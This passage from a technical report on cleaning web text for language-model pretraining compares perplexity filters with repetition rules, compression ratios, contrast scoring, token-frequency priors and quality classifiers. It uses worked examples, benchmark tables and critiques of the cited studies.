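The sample also contained very few duplicates. It was about one part in 360,000 of a 240-trillion-token pool, so a page with 1,000 copies in the pool would almost never appear in the sample twice. Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change their conclusions. But Hernandez and colleagues and Chudnovsky and colleagues found that this kind of repetition harms models, so training on the full crawl without deduplication is riskier than the sample suggests.

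The amount of computation also matters. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the raw text beat RefinedWeb after about one epoch on the 670-million-token sample, three on a 2-billion-token sample, and ten on a 10-billion-token one. Mohri and colleagues estimate from runs with models of up to 7 billion parameters that the full pool would win at about 10³⁰ operations, around 2,000 times their estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest pretraining runs.

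Lower benchmark scores are the least certain of the three harms. Mohri and colleagues saw roughly the same trends on three question-answering benchmarks as in the loss, but the benchmark results were much noisier. Muennighoff and colleagues found that deduplication raised scores for models trained on the noisy OSCAR corpus and lowered them for models trained on the cleaner C4. Neither study trained otherwise identical models with and without a known amount of text that repeats itself, so neither shows how much the pages a perplexity filter wrongly keeps lower benchmark scores.

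## Ways to catch what perplexity misses

A neural model gives repeated text a low perplexity because it can copy, but a short program can detect the repetition by counting how much of a page occurs more than once. DeepMind's developers took this approach for their Gopher model. They considered ranking documents by likelihood but decided against it. In their report, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), they note that repetitious text, for example, can have a high likelihood without being high quality.

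### Counting repeated lines and phrases

The Gopher developers removed a web page if it went over any of these limits:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Share of lines that are duplicates | 0.30 |
| Share of paragraphs that are duplicates | 0.30 |
| Share of characters in duplicate lines | 0.20 |
| Share of characters in duplicate paragraphs | 0.20 |
| Share of characters in the most frequent sequence of 2, 3 or 4 words | 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 |
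| Share of characters in all repeated sequences of 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 words | 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 |

They needed several measures because some pages repeat many short phrases and others repeat a few long passages. The following invented advertisement shows the difference:

"Best kettle deals. Buy the best kettle today. Our best kettle ships free. Best kettle prices here."

It has 78 letters, and the most frequent two-word sequence, "best kettle", accounts for 40 of them, a fraction of 0.51, which is well above the limit of 0.20. But no sequence of five words occurs twice, so the rules on longer sequences detect no repetition.

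Some developers count occurrences instead of characters. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) keeps Gopher's limits but divides the count of the most frequent two-word sequence by the total count of two-word sequences. The advertisement has 16 two-word sequences, and four are "best kettle", so it scores 0.25, which still breaks the rule but by much less.

The plumber's advertisement that scored well in C4 repeats "Plumber Leopold", which has 14 letters. It would break Gopher's two-word rule if the name appeared at least once every 70 letters, or roughly every 14 words, so an advertiser who wrote slightly longer sentences would pass the rule.

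Limits on repeated text depend on the corpus. *The German Commons* (2025), a collection of openly licensed German text, allows repeated five-word sequences to make up 39% of a document's characters, compared with Gopher's 15%. Its limit for the most frequent two-word sequence is stricter, at 7% compared with Gopher's 20%.

Tighter limits can also discard a lot of text for little benefit. Penedo and colleagues tried many extra rules while building FineWeb. One lowered the limits on repeated five- to ten-word sequences to between 0.1 and 0.05, which removed 10.9% of the tokens and produced a model with an average benchmark accuracy of 42.60%. Another cut the limits on the most frequent short sequences to about half of Gopher's, which removed 56.7% of the tokens and produced an accuracy of 42.58%. Accuracy for all 16 filters in their list was between 42.0% and 42.9%, so neither repetition rule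 stood out.

The evidence that Gopher's own rules help is indirect. The developers trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 5 gigabytes of text from each stage of their pipeline. The rule-based filters greatly lowered the loss on three held-out tasks, and deduplication lowered it further. The developers did not report the effect of the repetition rules separately from that of the other filters.

Counting repeated text misses spam pages whose template changes a word in every phrase, and boilerplate that appears only once on a page. It can also remove song lyrics, forms and tables that repeat for good reason. The Gopher developers applied the rules only to web pages they had collected themselves, not to books, news or code.

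### Compression ratio

A compression program such as gzip provides a similar check without counting words. When a passage has already occurred in the last 32 kilobytes, gzip replaces it with a short reference to the earlier copy. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, so a very low ratio means that the page is repetitive.

If the nonsense sentence from the earlier example has 100 characters, a page of 25 copies takes up about 2,500 bytes. Gzip would shrink it to roughly 130 bytes, a ratio of 0.05. A typical page of English prose has a ratio of about 0.4 to 0.5, so a minimum ratio of 0.2 would remove the nonsense page and keep the prose.

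However, compression can fail in the same way as perplexity when the page has only a few copies of the sentence. One copy barely compresses, because gibberish has few patterns. Three copies take up 300 bytes and shrink to about 110, a ratio of 0.37, which is close to that of ordinary prose. The disorder of the sentence and the repetition offset each other, as they do in a perplexity score. A rule on repeated ten-word sequences avoids this problem because it would count nearly the whole page as duplicated.

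Compression is more useful for explaining a low perplexity. Gzip isn't trained on any text, so a page can get a very low compression ratio only by repeating itself. A cookie notice that a reference model has memorized might have a perplexity of 1.6 and an ordinary compression ratio. Twenty-five copies of a nonsense sentence would score low on both.

### Cutting off both ends of the ranking

The simplest defense within perplexity filtering is to keep only text with mid-range perplexity. This removes single-copy gibberish and extreme repetition, but keeps the nonsense sentence with two to four copies and the spam template with random filler.

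A developer could fix the first of these by deleting repeated lines before scoring. The nonsense page would then contain one copy, with a perplexity of 403 instead of 13.9, and the filter would reject it. This wouldn't help with the template, because its lines all differ.

Keeping only the middle band also discards useful text from both ends. Seo and colleagues mixed questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, into the Dolma corpus and counted how many survived each filter. A filter that kept the middle half by perplexity retained 29% of the questions, while random selection would have kept 50%. A filter that kept the middle 40% retained 22%. This shows that unusual, carefully written text often falls outside the middle band, though it doesn't show that a model trained on the filtered text would do worse on the exam.

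### Subtracting one model's score from another's

A single reference model can't distinguish text that resembles good writing from text that any model would find easy. Robert Moore and William Lewis proposed a solution in 2010, when they were selecting training text for machine translation. They trained one language model on the kind of text they wanted and another on general text, then scored each sentence by the difference:

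score = H_wanted − H_general

Here H is the average negative log-likelihood per token. A negative score means the model trained on the wanted text predicts the sentence better than the other model does, so a developer keeps the sentences with the lowest scores. A cookie notice scores close to zero if both models predict it almost perfectly.

With neural models, subtraction should also remove most of the reward for repetition. Suppose the nonsense sentence has a loss of 6 nats per token under the first model and 5 under the second, and both models predict the repeats equally well. The average difference per token is then 1.0 for one copy, 0.33 for three and 0.04 for 25. A good sentence has a negative difference, which would also move toward zero with repetition. Repetition can therefore make a bad page look neutral but not excellent, and whether the filter keeps it depends on how strict the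 cut-off is.

Kim, Ha and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking KenLM*, applied the idea to n-gram filters for web text. They trained a good model on 300,000 samples of scientific papers and 300,000 of textbook-style text. They trained a bad model on a million tweets and about 776,000 spam messages. Both were 6-gram KenLM models, and each page's score was

score = α × (P_good − m_good) / s_good − (1 − α) × (P_bad − m_bad) / s_bad

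where P is the page's perplexity under a model, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that model's perplexities over the corpus, and α is 0.7. Lower scores are better. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the two models' perplexities on a common scale.

Suppose a casino advertisement and a lecture transcript both have perplexity 0.6 standard deviations below average under the good model. A filter using only that model would treat them alike. If the advertisement's perplexity is 1.25 standard deviations below average under the bad model, its combined score is 0.7 × (−0.6) − 0.3 × (−1.25) = −0.045. If the transcript's is one standard deviation above average under the bad model, it scores −0.72 and ranks far ahead, because lower scores are better. Kim and colleagues show an online roulette advertisement that the good model alone accepted but the combination removed.

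They tested the filter on 211 million web pages that a model that needs much more compute had already scored for educational value. They counted pages scoring at least 2.5 as good and measured recall, the share of good pages each method kept.

| Method | Recall when keeping 30% of pages | Recall when keeping 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| KenLM trained on Wikipedia | 0.55 | 0.85 |
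| Good KenLM | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| fastText classifier trained on the same good and bad text | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Good KenLM minus bad KenLM | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Much of the improvement over the usual Wikipedia model came from better examples of good text. Subtracting the bad model's score raised recall from 0.71 to 0.82, but increased processing time on a 128-core machine from 37 minutes to 65. Recall fell to 0.79 when the bad model was also trained on hate speech and other toxic text. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to such text being too unlike ordinary web pages.

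They did not train a language model on the filtered text because of the cost, so the experiment measures agreement with the educational score, not the quality of the training data. That score favors a filter whose good examples are textbooks and papers. They also appear to have chosen α on the same pages they used for the test. Finally, they used perplexities instead of their logarithms, so a few pages with very high perplexities can inflate the standard deviation and shrink the differences between ordinary pages.

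Tweets contain a lot of informal writing and dialect, so the bad model may penalize these as well as spam. Kim and colleagues count the removal of "communication-style" text as a success, but a developer who wants a model to understand such writing would need different bad examples.

A 6-gram model can't copy from earlier in a page, so repeating a page's text hardly changes either perplexity. The combined filter would probably reject the plumber's advertisement because it resembles spam, but keep a good paragraph pasted twenty times.

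### Token frequencies instead of perplexity

Seo and colleagues (ICLR 2026) replaced the reference model with a table of token frequencies. Their method builds on an old observation from codebreaking that the most frequent words in a language are mostly function words such as "the" and "is", while content words such as "president" are rarer. Well-formed text in a given language tends to mix the two in similar proportions, so a page with an unusual mixture is probably noise.

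They define the prior of a token as its share of all the tokens in the corpus, and compute two numbers for each document:

- μ, the mean of the logarithms of its tokens' priors
- σ, the standard deviation of the priors themselves

The filter then computes the median of each measure over the corpus and each document's distance from that median. It discards the documents farthest from either median, an equal number for each measure, until the selection is small enough.

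The table shows how this works on very short texts, using invented priors of 0.05 for "the", 0.01 for "is", 0.00002 for "boiling", and 0.00001 for "kettle", "lantern" and "invoice".

| Text | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|
| the kettle is boiling | −7.48 | 0.021 |
| kettle boiling lantern invoice | −11.34 | 0.000004 |
| the is the is | −3.80 | 0.020 |
| boiling the is kettle | −7.48 | 0.021 |
| the kettle is boiling, 100 times | −7.48 | 0.021 |

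If the first sentence is typical of the corpus, both measures flag the list of nouns, but only μ flags the string of function words.

In Dolma, the documents with the most extreme μ were pages of line breaks and spaces at one end, and foreign scripts or special characters at the other. Those with the most extreme σ were mostly lists, such as bibliographies, tables of abbreviations and strings of loosely related nouns. Seo and colleagues show examples of both μ and σ outliers that perplexity did not flag. When each measure was used to discard a tenth of the corpus, μ also discarded nearly half of the documents that perplexity did, compared with the tenth expected by chance. The two measures are therefore related but far from interchangeable.

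Seo and colleagues then kept half of a 6.3-billion-token sample of Dolma with each of several filters and trained GPT-2-style models on the results, going through the selected text about twice. They tested the models on 20 benchmarks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0. DSIR, one of the filters they compared, is a contrast method like Moore and Lewis's that uses counts of words and word pairs. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter models:

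| Filter | Average | Symbolic problems | World knowledge | Language understanding | Commonsense | Reading | Time to filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 13.22 | 5.52 | 6.14 | 0.44 | 3.59 | – |
| fastText classifier | 7.09 | 11.93 | 6.71 | 6.89 | 6.11 | 3.82 | 3.6 hours |
| DSIR | 7.56 | 12.67 | 7.03 | 7.31 | 6.84 | 3.97 | 4 hours |
| Perplexity, middle half | 8.22 | 7.91 | 9.98 | 7.34 | 11.91 | 3.96 | 216 GPU-hours |
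| Token priors | 9.20 | 11.13 | 9.53 | 10.31 | 11.27 | 3.79 | 15 minutes |

The prior filter beat the perplexity filter by 0.98 points on average, and about two thirds of that gap came from symbolic problems. No filter beat the unfiltered corpus on those problems, so the prior filter's advantage was mostly that it did less damage. Nearly all of the perplexity filter's drop on symbolic problems came from matching brackets, where the score fell from 13.0 to 0.6, and simple algorithms, where it fell from 37.1 to 25.2. About 13% of Dolma is source code, and the perplexity filter probably discarded much of it.

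When the whole corpus was GitHub code, perplexity filtering no longer hurt the larger model. Its average score on six symbolic tasks was 9.51 without filtering, 11.21 with perplexity filtering and 12.03 with prior-based filtering. A 137-million-parameter model scored 10.15, 9.82 and 12.19 respectively. The reference model in this experiment had also trained on code, so ordinary code was no longer unusual.

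The prior filter's results also depend on its settings. Keeping a quarter of Dolma instead of half cut the average score from 9.20 to 6.21. With the smaller tokenizer from Google's T5, the average was 8.11, slightly below the 8.22 from perplexity filtering. Adding GitHub text to the corpus used for counting frequencies, but not to the training data, raised the average to 9.48 and the symbolic score to 12.22.

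To test whether the filter rejects specialist writing, Seo and colleagues inserted invented rare terms into ordinary passages of 512 tokens. With seven terms, 98% of the passages stayed within the middle half of the μ ranking, but with nine, only 67% did. The original passages were close to the median, so they could shift furthest before leaving that range. A technical page that already had an unusual mixture of words would leave it with fewer added terms.

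Perplexity filtering costs more than the prior filter, but the gap is smaller than 216 GPU-hours against 15 minutes suggests. Of the 216 GPU-hours, 160 went into training the reference model, which a developer would do once and reuse for a much larger corpus, and 56 went into scoring the sample. The prior filter took 15 minutes on a machine with 40 processors, or roughly 10 processor-hours, and it counted frequencies in only a tenth of the corpus. It is still far cheaper, because ordinary processors cost much less than GPUs.

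### Does the argument for token frequencies hold up?

Seo and colleagues present the prior filter as an approximation of perplexity, and support this with a derivation that has two errors. The first, a missing minus sign in the exponent of their perplexity formula, is harmless. The formula as written gives the inverse of perplexity, which can never be above 1, but they report average perplexities of 460 and 4,702, so their experiments evidently used the usual definition.

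The other error affects the argument. They use Bayes' rule to split the probability of each token into a likelihood and a prior. The full rule is

p(token | context) = p(context | token) × p(token) / p(context)

They drop p(context) and write that the left side is proportional to the rest. This is fine when comparing possible next tokens after the same context, because p(context) is the same for all of them. But a filter compares documents with different contexts, so p(context) can vary.

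The kettle sentence from the start of the report shows how large the missing term can be. The contexts before its four tokens have probabilities of 1, 0.1, 0.001 and 0.0004, and the logarithms of these add up to −17.0, compared with a log-probability of −9.2 for the whole sentence. The missing term grows quickly with length, since each new token adds the log-probability of everything before it.

The mean μ matches the prior term in this formula, apart from the division by length, but that alone doesn't show that μ tracks perplexity. Seo and colleagues also argue that σ behaves like the likelihood term. Their proof assumes that there are only two types of token, function words and content words, and that noise is any text with the wrong ratio between them, so a filter that measures the ratio is bound to find the noise. The measured overlap between the documents that the two filters discard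 is better evidence for the approximation.

Token counts also ignore word order. In the last two rows of the kettle table, shuffling the sentence or repeating it 100 times leaves μ and σ unchanged. Seo and colleagues use "Tom is a happy boy" in their conference slides as an example of well-formed text with the right ratio. A page that only repeats that sentence has the same ratio and would pass.

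This matters because the prior filter is presented as a remedy for perplexity's trouble with repetitive noise. It helps with repeated gibberish, whose rare tokens stay rare however many copies there are. For repeated ordinary text, it works worse than keeping the middle band of perplexity scores. The table gives the expected result of each method on five kinds of page, based on how the scores work and assuming a neural reference model for perplexity.

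| Page | Middle band of perplexity | Rules on repeated phrases | Token priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, one copy | Rejects | Keeps | Rejects |
| Gibberish, three copies | Keeps | Rejects | Rejects |
| Ordinary sentence, 25 copies | Rejects | Rejects | Keeps |
| Memorized cookie notice, one copy | Rejects | Keeps | Keeps |
| Ordinary text with its words shuffled | Rejects | Keeps | Keeps |

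The middle band and the repetition rules together reject all five, but the repetition rules and the prior filter together would still accept the last two. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can't detect meaningless text with a normal mix of words, and say it can be combined with perplexity.

The benchmark results are encouraging but not conclusive. Seo and colleagues report no measure of variation between training runs, and some of the tests are small. COPA, one of the three commonsense tasks, has 100 two-choice questions, so the score of a model near the guessing rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, or 10 after rescaling. An error of that size could move the overall average by about 0.7 points, most of the gap between the prior filter and perplexity. However, Seo and colleagues did see the same ordering with 3-billion-parameter models and longer training.

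They also used the same learning rate for every filter. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, showed why this is risky. They trained 125-million-parameter models on the DCLM dataset and on a version with stricter deduplication. The original gave better held-out loss and benchmark results at one learning rate, and the stricter version gave better results on both at a slightly higher one.

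Wang and colleagues recommend training the small test models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 ways of preparing data, the resulting ranking correlated above 0.95 with the ranking for 1-billion-parameter models whose settings they tuned separately for each dataset. Nobody has repeated the comparison between priors and perplexity in this way.

### Classifiers and perplexity correlations

A classifier trained to separate good text from web text is also a contrast method. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier's score for a document x is

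s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

This ranks documents by the ratio of p_good to p_web. Moore and Lewis's score is the negative logarithm of the same kind of ratio, divided by length. Both favor documents that are likely under the good text and unlikely under the general text.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered with increasing strictness. As the filter got stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose. But for most sets of good examples, the models eventually got worse at predicting the good examples themselves, because the classifier favored the part of the good set that was least like the web and ignored the rest.

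They also built a large "good" corpus from the top 20% of web text by one classifier's score. A model trained directly on it got 50.1% on a downstream test. They then used that corpus as the good examples for a new classifier, and a model trained on the top 1% of web text by the new score got 53.8%. They conclude that filtering works mainly by removing bad text, not by imitating good text. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the "good" corpus was 20% of the web text while the final selection was only 1%. Their advice against selecting a tiny set of the best documents is also somewhat at odds with the finding that stricter filters usually gave better accuracy.

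A classifier meant mainly to remove bad text needs repetitive pages among its bad examples. A fastText classifier averages over the words and word pairs in a document, so a paragraph pasted twenty times scores about the same as the paragraph alone, and the page is kept if the paragraph would be. Seo and colleagues found that many of the documents their fastText classifier rated as certain to be high quality were plainly noisy or nonsensical. They suspect that the classifier had learned to favor anything that looked like code or mathematics. Ask-LLM, which uses a far more capable model, also gave a high rating to the citation repeated in three formats.

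Selecting text by perplexity correlations doesn't require deciding in advance what good text looks like. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto computed the loss of 90 public models on text from 9,841 websites. They selected the sites where lower loss correlated most strongly with higher benchmark scores, then trained a fastText classifier on the selection to choose individual pages from a larger corpus.

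In tests on eight benchmarks with 160-million-parameter models, their method had an average rank of 1.75 out of seven selection methods, compared with 3.75 for no selection. The best handmade classifier had an average rank of 1.375, with the right language chosen by hand for each test. In later experiments with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, their method beat the DataComp-LM classifier on lightly processed web text, and its lead grew with model size. It gave no benefit on text that was already heavily filtered. This was predictable from the correlations, which were similar for almost every site in the filtered corpus, mostly between 0.29 and 0.33.

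It is unclear how this method would score a repetitive site. All the models would have a low loss there because they can copy, but the method uses only their ranking. Yan and colleagues found that larger models copy templates better, and larger models also tend to do better on benchmarks. A site full of templated spam could therefore show a strong correlation unrelated to its value as training text. Running the repetition rules before computing the correlations would remove the worst of these sites.
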